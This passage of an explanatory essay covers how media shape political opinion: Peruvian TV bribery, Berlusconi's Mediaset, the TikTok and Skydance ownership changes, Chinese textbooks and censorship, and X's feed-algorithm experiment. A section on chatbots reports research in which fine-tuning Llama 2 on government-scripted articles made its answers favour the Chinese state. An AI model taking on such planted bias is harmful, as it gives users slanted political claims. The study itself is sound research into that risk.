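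The government was already weak by then. The economy had grown by only 1.2% a year since 1998, and many Peruvians believed that Fujimori had rigged his re-election that May. After secret recordings of Ukraine's President Leonid Kuchma came out in the same year, thousands of people protested, but he stayed in power. The Ukrainian recordings were audio only, whereas Peruvians saw the money change hands on video. Ukrainians could read transcripts on the internet, but Kuchma controlled newspapers and television.

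### Price and influence

The bribes don't measure how much television influenced voters. A bribe can fall anywhere between the least the seller will accept and the most the buyer will pay. Suppose a majority in Congress was worth $2 million a month to Montesinos and the silence of the television channels was worth $4 million. He might have got the majority for $300,000, because so many members were willing to sell, while the channel owners held out for $3 million. Judging by the bribes, television would then look ten times as valuable to him as Congress, when it was only twice as valuable.

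Montesinos could also take over a channel by force. Baruch Ivcher, the majority owner of Channel 2, said he had refused $19 million for a government veto over the channel's news. In 1997, after the channel reported on the torture of intelligence agents and on Montesinos's unexplained income, the government took away Ivcher's Peruvian citizenship. Foreigners could not own a television channel, so a judge gave control of Channel 2 to minority shareholders loyal to Montesinos. The seizure led to demonstrations in Lima, and the US House of Representatives condemned it. The price Montesinos paid for a channel probably depended in part on how much trouble seizing it would cause.

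Like an advertiser, Montesinos paid for the effect he expected. He monitored the news around the clock but couldn't measure its effect on voters, and he was spending public money. He also misjudged or failed to buy the channel that helped bring him down. The 2000 election results can't show whether the coverage influenced voters, because the count was rigged.

He mostly bought silence with his contracts. The government's fall suggests he was right to fear exposure, but a politician can benefit from keeping a scandal off the air even if favourable news persuades almost nobody.

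### Berlusconi's path to power

Researchers have measured television's effect on votes in Italy. Until 1976, Italian law reserved television for the state, and afterwards it allowed private stations to broadcast only locally. Silvio Berlusconi launched Canale 5 in 1980 and got around the restriction by having many local stations show the same programmes at the same time. He bought two competing networks between 1982 and 1984. His television business was later named Mediaset.

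In October 1984, prosecutors in Turin and Rome said the arrangement broke the law and demanded that Mediaset's transmitters be disconnected. Prime Minister Bettino Craxi, a political ally of Berlusconi, issued an emergency decree that let the arrangement continue, and Parliament later made the decree law. Mediaset reached about half the population in 1985, 87% in 1987 and 98% by the end of 1990.

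Corruption scandals destroyed Italy's governing parties in 1992 and 1993. The main left-wing party, which had grown out of the Communist Party, seemed likely to win the next election and wanted to reform the television industry. Berlusconi founded a party, Forza Italia, in December 1993, three months before the vote. His coalition won, and he became prime minister. His first government was short-lived, but his coalition won again in 2001 and 2008.

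### Early viewers and their votes

For most of the 1980s, Mediaset broadcast soap operas, cartoons, quiz shows and sport. It introduced news programmes only in 1991, when nearly everyone could receive its channels. In *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV*, Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2019) asked whether places that received this entertainment earlier were more likely to vote for Berlusconi. A 2017 draft with the same title by Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2017) gives the method in detail. In simplified form, their equation was:

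vote = β × signal + γ × unobstructed signal + local area + other characteristics

- Vote is a party's share of the vote in a municipality.
- Signal is the strength of Mediaset's signal there in 1985, measured in standard deviations.
- Unobstructed signal is the strength it would have had with no hills in the way.
- Local area limits the comparison to places in the same electoral district and the same local labour market.
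- The other characteristics include altitude, income and education.
- β is the change in the vote, in percentage points, when the signal is one standard deviation stronger.

If two neighbouring towns are the same distance from a transmitter but one lies behind a ridge, the ridge blocks that town's signal but shouldn't otherwise affect how its people vote. Berlusconi could hardly have planned such differences, since he had taken over most of the transmitters from local stations and entered politics almost a decade later. Compared in this way, places with a stronger signal had not voted differently in the five national elections from 1976 to 1992. They were still somewhat richer and better educated, so Durante and colleagues also adjusted for income and education.

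| Election | Effect on Forza Italia's vote share (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 1994 | 0.9 |
| 1996 | 0.7 |
| 2001 | 0.8 |
| 2006 | 0.9 |
| 2008 | 1.0 |
| 2013 | 0.2 (not statistically significant) |

The effect in 1994 was slightly larger than the shift that DellaVigna and Kaplan attributed to Fox News, and it came from programmes with no political content. Comparing only pairs of neighbouring municipalities gave similar results. There are no data on who watched Mediaset in the early 1980s, so one can't calculate a persuasion rate.

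All these places had Mediaset by 1990, so the table compares places with more and less exposure to it. Durante and his colleagues estimate that places reached before 1985 had about seven years of entertainment by 1990 and the others about four. If every year had the same effect, Mediaset's programmes in the 1980s would have added about 1.5 points to Forza Italia's vote nationally. This figure is rough because it also assumes that one standard deviation of signal strength is equal to three years of access.

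Small shifts can decide many seats when the candidate with the most votes in a district wins. Durante and his colleagues calculate that without the entertainment, Berlusconi's coalition would have lost 18 of the 463 district seats it contested with the left in 1994. They estimate 61 seats for 1996, though he still narrowly lost that election.

### Why entertainment affected voting

The effect came from the people who watched the most television. In surveys of individual voters, a signal one standard deviation stronger raised the probability of voting for Forza Italia by 7.8 percentage points among people who had been under ten in 1985, and by 9.8 points among those who had been 55 or older. It had no clear effect on people between those ages.

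Older viewers seem to have formed a habit of watching Mediaset. Those with the stronger signal were about 17 percentage points more likely to get their news mainly from Mediaset after 1991, and its news was biased towards Berlusconi. Entertainment may have affected this group's votes mostly by drawing them to slanted news.

When tested as adults in 2012, the children from places with a stronger signal scored about a quarter of a standard deviation lower in numeracy and a fifth of a standard deviation lower in literacy. They were also 13 percentage points less likely to be interested in politics and 10 percentage points less likely to belong to a voluntary association. Durante and his colleagues suggest that entertainment took time away from reading and from activities with other people. Berlusconi stood to gain from these changes because he used simpler language than other party leaders and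 was more popular among less educated voters.

This explanation is less certain than the effect on votes. The margin of error for numeracy runs from about 1 to 30 points lower. Durante and his colleagues also used the signal in the town where people lived when they took the test, although some must have moved since 1985. If the most able children were more likely to leave towns with good reception, that alone could produce a difference. The armed forces' psychological tests of men born between 1973 and 1978 showed a similar pattern, which makes it less likely that such moves explain the result.

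But lower skills can't explain the 1994 result, because almost none of those children were old enough to vote. The effect in that election probably came mainly from older viewers who had become attached to Mediaset. The children could matter more in later elections, as they reached voting age and older viewers died.

In 2013, when Forza Italia's advantage disappeared, the Five Star Movement, a new party led by the comedian Beppe Grillo, gained an extra 0.5 points in places with early access to Mediaset. The party leaned left, but Grillo also attacked the political establishment in plain language. The American Economic Association's *Entertainment and the rise of populism* (2019) reports no sign in surveys that Mediaset's viewers had become more conservative. Television may therefore have changed what people wanted from any politician, not only their attitude to Berlusconi. The result for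 Grillo's party is one of dozens of estimates from a single study, so it supports this idea only weakly.

### TikTok's American owners

Berlusconi needed the government's permission to keep broadcasting. American media companies also depend on the government when they want to merge or when Congress orders them to sell. A 2024 law required the Chinese company ByteDance to give up control of TikTok's American business or face a ban, because politicians feared that ByteDance could share users' data with the Chinese authorities or spread the authorities' views. TikTok and Beijing rejected these claims.

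President Donald Trump arranged a sale, which closed in January 2026. Jain reports in *Meta's TikTok Threat Just Became Bigger Than Oracle* that Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX each hold 15% of the new joint venture, and ByteDance holds 19.9%. That leaves about 35% for other investors. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times, citing the company's announcement, reports that the venture is responsible for American users' data, the security of the algorithm and content moderation, while TikTok's global business still runs advertising and online shopping.

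The US Justice Department concluded in July 2026 that TikTok works independently of ByteDance. It said the app had revised ByteDance's original recommendation algorithm under its new owners, according to The Straits Times' *White House lifts curbs on TikTok use on US government devices*. The White House then allowed TikTok on government devices again. Trump has credited the app with helping him win the 2024 election.

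In *bytedance*, Masnick, Bode and Gellis of the technology blog Techdirt describe the sale of TikTok as a gift to Trump's friends and note that users never had to switch to a new app. The new owners' political connections give them a possible motive to change what people see. Finding out whether they have done so would require comparing TikTok's recommendations before and after the sale.

### The Ellison family's television networks

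Larry Ellison founded Oracle, which owns 15% of TikTok and provides its American cloud storage and security. His son David runs Skydance, a film company that took over Paramount and its television network CBS in August 2025. Oracle has many other shareholders, so its TikTok stake belongs only partly to the Ellison family.

Paramount needed federal approval for that takeover while Trump was suing it over an interview on the CBS programme *60 Minutes*. It paid him $16 million to settle in July 2025, and regulators approved the takeover later that month. According to The Independent's *Paramount and Skydance close their $8 billion merger*, Skydance had promised regulators that it would watch for bias at CBS News and appoint someone to review complaints. Critics called the settlement a disguised bribe. The timing fits the accusation but doesn't prove that the money bought the approval.

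On 6 October 2026 the company completed its purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery, which owned CNN and HBO, and took the name Skydance. It paid $81 billion, or nearly $111 billion including debt, according to Hindustan Times' *Paramount completes $81 billion takeover of Warner Bros Discovery in Hollywood mega-merger*. The Ellison family, the investment firm RedBird and the sovereign wealth funds of Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Abu Dhabi led the investors, as The Standard's *Paramount completes Warner Bros takeover, creating Skydance* reports. The family and RedBird held all the voting shares at closing. TheWrap's *What Elon Musk's Skydance Bet Really Means* cites a later report that Elon Musk, who owns X, had invested about $1 billion. It found no evidence that he has influenced programmes.

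The Trump administration approved the purchase without conditions, but 12 states sued to stop it. To settle, Skydance agreed that within 180 days, or by early April 2027, it would set up a board to protect the independence of CBS News and CNN. Skydance's own leaders will choose the board's members (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *CNN now has a new owner*).

David Ellison says that corporate managers will stay out of editorial decisions. He has kept Mark Thompson in charge of CNN, while Bari Weiss, whom he hired, runs CBS News separately. In the summer of 2026 CBS dismissed several senior journalists from *60 Minutes*. Former employees have alleged interference in their journalism, which Weiss and others deny, according to CinemaBlend's *Scott Pelley Has Advice For CNN Staffers After Paramount Merger*. Some commentators fear that CNN will avoid offending Trump, whose administration moved in September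 to bar the network from the White House. Ellison was asked at a conference whether the two news organisations would eventually merge, and he neither promised it nor ruled it out, according to CinemaBlend's *I’ve Wondered If Bari Weiss’ CBS News Will Merge With CNN*.

Montesinos had to deal with every large channel separately, and each owner could refuse. A government that wanted quieter coverage from both CBS and CNN would now need to pressure only one company, though many other broadcasters, newspapers and websites could still report what those two left out.

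## China: what a state gains by controlling schoolbooks and the internet

The Chinese Communist Party has far more control over information than Montesinos had in Peru. It writes the politics textbooks, directs the newspapers and blocks many foreign websites, so it can influence what people learn from childhood onwards. Researchers can't compare China with an identical country that lacks these controls, but they have measured what happened when the party changed its textbooks, and they have given some students a way around the censorship to see what they would do.

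### A new politics textbook

Between 2004 and 2010, nearly every Chinese province introduced new high school textbooks. The education ministry said schooling should give students "a correct worldview", and politics classes were meant to do this. The new politics books taught that the government's authority rests on the rule of law. They mentioned elections 120 times, up from twice in the old books, but said that political participation is orderly only under the party's leadership. They also warned that markets left to themselves cause waste, instability and inequality.

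Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and Ideology*, used the gradual introduction of the new curriculum as a natural experiment. Students who started high school a year apart in the same province could use entirely different textbooks for three years and then take different university entrance exams based on them. In 2013 the researchers surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates from 29 provinces at Peking University. As in the study of Globo's signal in Brazil, they adjusted for lasting differences between places and for nationwide changes over time.

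Richer provinces tended to change their books earlier, so the timing wasn't random. But students' views shifted abruptly toward the government's with the first students to use the new books, and hadn't been moving that way before.

| Subject | What the government wanted | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Officials | More trust | Students trusted officials more and thought bribery less common and less effective |
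| Democracy | Support for China's own version | Students saw China as more democratic and were warier of unrestricted democracy |
| Markets | Support for a large state role | Students were more sceptical of free markets |
| National identity | A stronger identity shared by all ethnic groups | No clear change |
| Environment | More concern | No clear change, and the estimates point the other way |

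Most of the views that changed shifted by about 10 to 20% of a standard deviation, while trust in local government shifted by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The share of students who rated their trust in local government 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 was nearly 12 percentage points higher among those who had used the new books. These students were less likely to have bought stocks or bonds, but they were not clearly more or less active in politics.

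The median persuasion rate across the questions was 8%, and more than a quarter of them had a rate above 20%. The rate for Fox News was 3 to 8% on the broad definition of a viewer. But a textbook has great advantages over a television channel, because students must study it for three years and pass an exam on it.

Peking University students are unusual in ways that could push the result in opposite directions. They are excellent students, so they probably learned the textbooks better than most, but they also have a reputation for being liberal and critical of the government, which may make them harder to persuade.

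### Did the students mean what they said?

Fewer than one in five undergraduates answered the online survey, so a year later Cantoni and his colleagues used paper questionnaires to get answers from 347 of 446 students who hadn't taken part. The effects went in the same direction as in the original survey for 8 of 12 groups of questions. That is weak support on its own, because chance alone would produce at least 8 matches out of 12 about one time in five. The results on trust in officials and on markets were similar in size to the originals, but the result on whether ordinary people can judge their leaders was quite different. The finding about trust is therefore better supported than the finding about unrestricted democracy.

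Students might also have repeated what they had learned for the exam, or hidden their opinions out of caution. But 65% gave local government a 3 or less, so many were willing to criticise. The new books had no effect on trust in banks, charities or foreign investors, so they didn't simply make students more agreeable. If fear explained the answers, one might expect a larger effect on students who disliked taking risks, but there wasn't one.

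Other surveys suggest that many Chinese people do hide their opinions. Researchers can test this with a list experiment. They show half of the respondents three harmless statements and the other half the same three plus "I support the party". Each person says only how many statements she agrees with, so nobody can tell which ones. If the averages are 1.5 and 2.1, about 60% of people support the party.

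Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick used this method in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024). More than 90% of respondents expressed support for the party when asked directly, but the lists implied that only 50 to 70% supported it. A 2019 study by Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg found gaps of about 25 points. These figures cast serious doubt on surveys of the Chinese government's popularity.

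They are less damaging to the textbook study, which measures a difference between two groups. If both groups exaggerated their trust by the same amount, the exaggeration would cancel out. The estimate would be wrong only if the new books changed how much students exaggerated, for instance by teaching them which opinions are safe to express. Even then, the government would gain something, because people who hide their doubts can't easily discover that others share them.

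### How long schooling can last

The students had left high school one to four years before the survey, and the party still governed them. Evidence from Germany covers a much longer period. In *Nazi Indoctrination and Anti-Semitic Beliefs in Germany* (2015), Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth analysed surveys from 1996 and 2006, more than fifty years after the Nazi government fell. Germans who had grown up under that government were two to three times as likely as the population as a whole to hold extreme anti-Semitic views.

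These people had also been through the Hitler Youth and been exposed to Nazi propaganda on the radio and in films, so schools were only part of the cause. They had also lived through the war at a particular age, which makes them hard to compare with people born earlier or later. But the difference was greatest in districts where anti-Semitic parties had done well before 1914, which a general effect of wartime childhood would not easily explain. Nazi teaching seems to have worked best on children whose neighbours already held similar prejudices.

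This is stronger evidence of a change in values than the Chinese survey provides. The hatred outlasted the government that taught it, and it persisted in West Germany even after schools and newspapers there began to condemn it.

### Students who ignored free news

A government that controls schoolbooks might still lose its influence if people could read foreign news. In the mid-2010s, the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign websites, shut out 9 of the world's 20 most popular news sites, including the BBC and *The New York Times*. Chen and Yang (2019) tested what happens when students can get past it in *The Impact of Media Censorship*. Their 2018 draft of the same title describes a randomised experiment with 1,800 university students in Beijing, some of whom were given software for reaching blocked sites, free for 18 months.

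Nearly half of the students who got only the software never used it. Fewer than 5% used it to read foreign news, according to a Stanford University summary, SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*

Another group received the software and four months of encouragement, first through newsletters about foreign websites and then through news quizzes with small cash rewards. These students went from spending almost no time on the Chinese edition of *The New York Times* to spending 5.6 minutes a week, while American subscribers spend about 13 minutes a week on the newspaper's website. The students kept reading after the rewards stopped, and when the free access ended, about 23% of those newly exposed to foreign news paid to keep it.

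The encouragement also affected what they knew and planned. SCCEI reports these differences from students without such exposure:

- They were 42% more likely to know about protests such as the 2014 Umbrella Movement in Hong Kong.
- They reported 21% less trust in the government.
- They rated the government's economic and political performance about 1.3 points lower on a scale from 1 to 10.
- They were 64% more likely to plan on graduate school abroad.

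They also expected slower economic growth, and the researchers had given them an incentive to forecast honestly. They did not become more likely to protest. On a scale combining all the measures, the median student moved from the 47th percentile to the 55th. If the scores follow a bell curve, the shift is about a fifth of a standard deviation. That is similar to the larger textbook effects, though the two studies asked different questions.

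### Control through lack of interest

Someone who has read only censored news has little way of knowing what it leaves out, so censorship can reduce demand for the information it hides. Chen and Yang think that students with access to blocked websites didn't try to read them because they underestimated how useful foreign news would be. Fear is an unlikely reason, since the students who received encouragement kept reading when they could no longer be paid for it.

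Censorship can't explain all of this indifference, since many students in free countries ignore the news too. But four months of encouragement had a lasting effect, which shows that some of the indifference came from inexperience.

News also spread slowly between students. If a student learned of a censored event from foreign news, her roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it. Suppose that 5 students in a dormitory of 100 read foreign news, and each has three roommates who don't. About two of those 15 roommates would learn of an event through them, and most of the dormitory would still not know about it. News may have spread further than this, because the researchers couldn't observe conversations outside the bedroom.

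Simulations based on Chen and Yang's estimates suggest that giving many more students free access would hardly weaken censorship, because so few would use it to read the news. Giving every student both access and encouragement to read the news would eventually inform nearly all of them. China's censorship therefore still works when some people can get around it, as long as few of them become curious about the news.

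### Friction and distraction

The political scientist Margaret Roberts explains in *Censored* (2018) how a government can take advantage of weak curiosity. Besides frightening people away from information, it can use friction, which makes information slower or more expensive to get, and flooding, which buries it under other material. Friction needs no threats and may go unnoticed. When a page loads slowly, a reader may blame the connection and open a different page.

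Software for getting past the Great Firewall was free or cost up to $25 a month when Chen and Yang began their experiment, and only about 3% of Chinese internet users regularly bought it. The government could have disrupted it far more thoroughly, but many businesses needed foreign websites. The government did cut off some of the cheaper services at sensitive times, such as the annual session of the national legislature. People with a strong reason to reach foreign sites could pay for a better connection, while most others didn't bother.

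Friction works less well when people notice it. In September 2014 the government suddenly blocked Instagram, which many people used every day. Chen and Yang summarise research by William Hobbs and Roberts, which found that many users responded by getting software to bypass the block and then visited other blocked sites for the first time.

The government also writes posts itself. In *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction, Not Engaged Argument* (2017), Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Roberts used leaked emails from one district's propaganda office to identify posts that government workers had written while posing as ordinary people. They estimated that the government produces about 448 million such posts a year. This figure is uncertain because they extrapolated from one district to the whole country.

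The content of the posts is clearer, and it surprised many observers. The writers mostly praised China, its revolutionary history and other patriotic subjects, and seldom argued with critics. They often posted in bursts when the authorities might have feared unrest. Cheerful posts could change the subject without drawing attention to the complaint, as an argument would have. Earlier work by the same three researchers found that China's censors allow a good deal of criticism of the government but delete posts that might bring people together to act. Montesinos had similar reasons to fear television, which let millions of Peruvians see the same crime at once.

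Foreign media can distract people too. Most East Germans could receive West German television, but the signal didn't reach the area around Dresden, which lies in a valley. In *Opium for the Masses* (2009), Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller used this natural experiment and formerly secret East German survey data to show that access to West German television made people more satisfied with life in East Germany and with its government. Viewers watched it mainly for entertainment, which seems to have made life under the regime easier to bear.

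East Germans had reason to lie in surveys, but applications to leave the country showed a pattern consistent with the survey answers. This result is compatible with the Beijing experiment, even though the effect on trust in the government was the opposite. Chen and Yang's students lost trust after they were paid to read news that few had chosen to read on their own. East Germans could choose what to watch and mostly chose entertainment.

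### State media in chatbots' training data

Under rules in force since August 2023, companies that offer chatbots or other generative AI to the public in China must ensure that the output upholds "core socialist values" and doesn't encourage people to overthrow the state. Services that could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment.

Chinese state media may also influence foreign chatbots, because AI companies train language models on text from the internet. State newspapers are often free to read, while many independent ones charge. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looked for state-directed articles in CulturaX, a public collection of training text. It found that 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents shared long passages with such articles, about 41 times as many documents as came from Chinese Wikipedia.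 Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share was 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of the text had already been copied elsewhere.

The researchers then gave Llama 2, an older model from Meta, extra training on Chinese text. After training on 6,400 articles scripted by the Chinese government, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons. After 64,000 scripted articles, it called China a democracy, whereas the original had called it an autocracy.

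Other Chinese news and ordinary Chinese web pages also made the answers more favourable, but to a lesser extent. Llama 2 was originally trained on relatively little Chinese text, so the extra articles may have affected it more than they would a model trained on plenty of it.

Companies don't disclose exactly what they train their chatbots on, so Waight and her colleagues looked for indirect signs of the same influence. They asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 questions about Chinese politics in both Chinese and English, then translated the answers so that nine assistants could compare them without knowing which language each question had been asked in. The assistants judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to the government 75% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was about 50%, as expected by chance. Tests of other models, with another language model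 as the judge, gave similar results, and the difference was larger in larger models.

The pattern extends beyond China. The researchers compared 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. Where the press was less free, chatbots tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English.

This doesn't prove that state media caused the difference. People who write in Chinese may think better of China for other reasons, and censorship also removes critical text that a model might otherwise learn from. The Llama experiment shows that state articles can have this effect, but only the companies that make commercial chatbots could test how much those articles affect their models. The commercial models in the study are also several generations old.

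The influence is probably greatest in languages with little text online, where one government can supply much of it. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which describes a collection of 118 million state media articles, reports that state media makes up 17.8% of web data in Uyghur, a language spoken mainly in western China. An AI company could make its chatbot answer the same way in every language, for example by translating each question into English first. But this would only hide the difference between languages, and any state media in the English training text would still affect the answers.

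## X: what a feed algorithm does to political opinion

A social media company can influence people just by choosing which posts they see first, even if it censors nothing. X, formerly Twitter, opens on a feed called For You, where a program called a feed algorithm chooses and orders posts for each user. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and endorsed Donald Trump for president in July 2024. Between those events, in the summer of 2023, four researchers ran an experiment to test whether the algorithm changed users' political views.

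### How the feed ranks posts

Suppose Maria opens the app. According to the notes that X (2026) published with its code, the system gathers recent posts from accounts she follows and adds posts by strangers that match what she has responded to before. It removes posts she has already seen and posts from accounts she has blocked. An AI model called Phoenix then uses her past behaviour to predict what she will do with each remaining post, and a formula turns the predictions into a score:

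score = sum of (weight × predicted probability) over all actions

- The predicted probability is the chance that Maria will take a particular action, such as replying to the post.
- The weight is the importance X gives that action. Reporting a post or blocking its author has a negative weight.

Antipov (2026) reports in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that X added its working weights to the published code on 13 August 2026. The table uses some of these weights, taken from *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unofficial guide whose author read the code with the help of AI. The predictions for Maria are invented.

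| Action | Weight | Hiking photo | Adds | Political post | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 4% | 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.5% | 0.025 | 3% | 0.150 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 0.2% | 0.040 |
| View | 0.004 per second | 5 seconds | 0.020 | 15 seconds | 0.060 |
| Report | −234 | 0% | 0 | 0.01% | −0.023 |
| Score | | | 0.115 | | 0.247 |

The political post ranks above the photo because Maria is more likely to argue in the replies, even though she is less likely to like it. If the chance that she would report it rose from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, its score would fall to 0.036 and the photo would rank higher.

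The weights multiply forecasts about a single viewer, not counts of what other people have done. Some users misread them as a points system in which one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are so rare that their weight has to be large to make any difference.

The system then multiplies the score of a stranger's post by 0.75. It also marks down repeated posts by the same author, so the second keeps 62.5% of its score and the third 43.75%. About 35 posts reach Maria's feed. X has also raised the weight on replies from 5 to 20 for original posts by people Maria follows who also follow her. By changing that one number, the company favours friends she is likely to answer.

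The published formula has no term for a post's accuracy or its politics. It counts a reply the same whether the person writing it is delighted or furious, so the ranking can favour whichever side provokes more replies. In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, the researcher Gregor Wiedemann argues that populist and right-wing accounts benefit because insults and outrage draw quick reactions. A study of 715 American users found that the feed amplifies posts that clash with users' own values, and that this affects Democrats more (Bonk, 2026, *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*).

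### Seven weeks on another feed

In 2023, X let users choose between the default algorithmic feed and a chronological feed, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, used this choice to run an experiment without X's help. They randomly assigned active American users to one feed or the other for an average of seven weeks between July and September, and 4,965 people completed the surveys before and after. The researchers preregistered the study, filing their plans before they collected the data.

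Before the experiment, 76% of the participants used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. Random assignment therefore produced four groups, with these results at the end:

| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithmic | Stayed algorithmic | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Share of policy priorities that Republicans stress | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
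| Called the investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Had no positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on made people more conservative on several subjects. It raised the priority they gave to issues such as inflation, immigration and crime by 4.7 percentage points, and the share who found the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable by 5.5 points. An index of all the questions on policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21).

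For the question about Trump, the persuasion rate is about 7%, because the 5.5-point rise came from the 80.4% who would not otherwise have held that view. This assumes everybody used the assigned feed. About 15% said they mostly hadn't, so the true rate is probably higher. The median rate for the new Chinese textbooks was 8%, but students had studied those for three years.

Switching the algorithm off had no measurable effect on political views. The index differed by 0.02 standard deviations between people who left the algorithm and people who stayed on it. These two groups were about three times as large as the other two, so the experiment would almost certainly have detected a shift back of 0.12. Neither switching the algorithm on nor switching it off changed which party people identified with or how hostile they felt towards the other party.

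### Why switching it off changed nothing

Gauthier and colleagues think that people went on following accounts the algorithm had introduced to them. Several hundred participants installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts on each feed, so the researchers could compare what the feeds contained:

| Kind of post | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
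| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

Liberal posts outnumbered conservative ones on both feeds, which is unsurprising given that 46% of participants were Democrats and 21% Republicans. The algorithm added only two or three conservative posts per hundred. It changed the sources of posts much more, cutting those from news organisations by more than half and showing more from activists. The posts it chose averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 on the chronological feed.

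Some people who switched to the algorithm began to follow conservative activists, whose posts would then also appear on their chronological feeds. By the end, those feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never left the chronological setting. A long-time user of the algorithm presumably already follows such accounts, so she still sees their posts after turning it off and has little reason to change her views.

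This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the main effect. Only 556 of the people who began on the chronological feed let the researchers see which accounts they followed. In a group of that size, a difference of 3.7 percentage points in the share following any conservative account comes to about ten people. Another, simpler explanation is that someone who has decided an investigation is unfair may go on thinking so without reminders.

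### Experiments on other feeds

The persistence of followed accounts might also explain an earlier result. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months. The users spent less time on the platforms and saw a very different mix of political content, but their political attitudes and their hostility towards the other party did not measurably change. Related experiments at Meta that removed reshared posts or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources also found no effect on opinions.

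The Facebook and Instagram experiment tested only what happens when people leave an algorithm they have used for years, which had no effect on X either. Its results therefore don't show that feed algorithms have little political influence, as many people concluded. Nobody has published a comparable test of switching Meta's algorithm on, so it is unclear whether the two platforms differ. An experiment in 2018 found that leaving Facebook altogether reduced political polarisation, and another in 2020 found fewer votes for Trump, although that result missed the study's preset threshold.

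A 2025 experiment in the journal *Science*, by Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues, changed how people felt about the other party. Their browser extension found posts on X that expressed contempt for political opponents or for democratic norms, then moved them up or down in users' feeds. The experiment ran for about ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, with roughly 1,250 users. Users who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about two points colder.

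Piccardi's team changed only the hostile posts, whereas switching on X's whole algorithm also brought more entertainment and less news. Those changes may have offset one another. The team's experiment also suggests a remedy, because it reduced hostility without X's cooperation or changes to the rest of the feed.

### How far the X result reaches

The estimate of what switching the algorithm on does comes from the 24% of participants, about 1,200 people, who began with the chronological feed. Choosing that feed takes some effort, and these participants were older, better educated and more interested in news than the rest. When Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics, the results hardly changed. They could not adjust for personality, though, and people who dislike having an algorithm choose for them might react to it differently. The experiment therefore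 can't show directly how much the algorithm had influenced the majority who already used it, although people who switched to it ended up with views much like theirs.

Participants were also paid $3 for completing both surveys and using the assigned feed, and up to $10 if they also ran the extension. The money may have kept some people on a feed they would otherwise have abandoned, which would make the effect larger than in ordinary life. But it can't explain the difference between the groups, because everyone got the same offer. It also seems unlikely that participants gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted, since people told to leave the algorithm should then have changed their answers too.

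A more serious limitation is that X has replaced its algorithm since the data were collected. According to Social Media Today, Musk says that AI alone has driven the algorithm since November 2025. The experiment shows that a feed algorithm can shift opinions within weeks, but not in which direction or how far X's current algorithm shifts them.

In 2023, the algorithm mainly shifted the opinions of Republicans and independents and hardly changed those of Democrats, although the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably. Walter Quattrociocchi, an expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), expects that ranking by engagement could favour other political views in other countries.

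X's influence is also limited because only about 21% of American adults say they use it. If all of them had responded to the algorithm as the participants did, the share of American adults who called the Trump investigations unacceptable would have risen by about 1.2 percentage points. This probably overstates the direct effect, because the participants used X more than the average user does. But many journalists and politicians use X, and they can pass on what they read there to people who don't use it.

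### Musk's own posts

An earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm, introduced in 2016, already favoured right-wing content before Musk owned the company, so the experiment doesn't show that he made the feed more conservative. The algorithm may have favoured conservative posts because they drew more reactions.

The evidence that Musk has used the platform to promote himself is more direct. In February 2023 the newsletter *Platformer* reported that engineers had multiplied the ranking scores of his posts by 1,000, after one of his posts about the Super Bowl drew fewer views than one by President Joe Biden. The report relied on people inside the company.

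*Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm* records that when the company published its code the following month, readers found labels for posts by Musk, by Republicans and by Democrats. Wiedemann reads the earlier code as showing a preference for Musk's posts. The labels alone are weak evidence of such a preference, since a company can also use them to monitor how different groups' posts are doing.

Musk would no longer need such labels. Wiedemann points out that the ranking model can now learn a bias from users' behaviour, and nobody can find that bias by reading the code. An owner who liked the result could keep it without changing anything.

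### Grok

X also has a chatbot, Grok, made by Musk's company xAI. Users can ask it questions in public by mentioning its account, and many use it to check a claim in someone else's post. Like other chatbots, Grok receives written instructions from its maker before each conversation.

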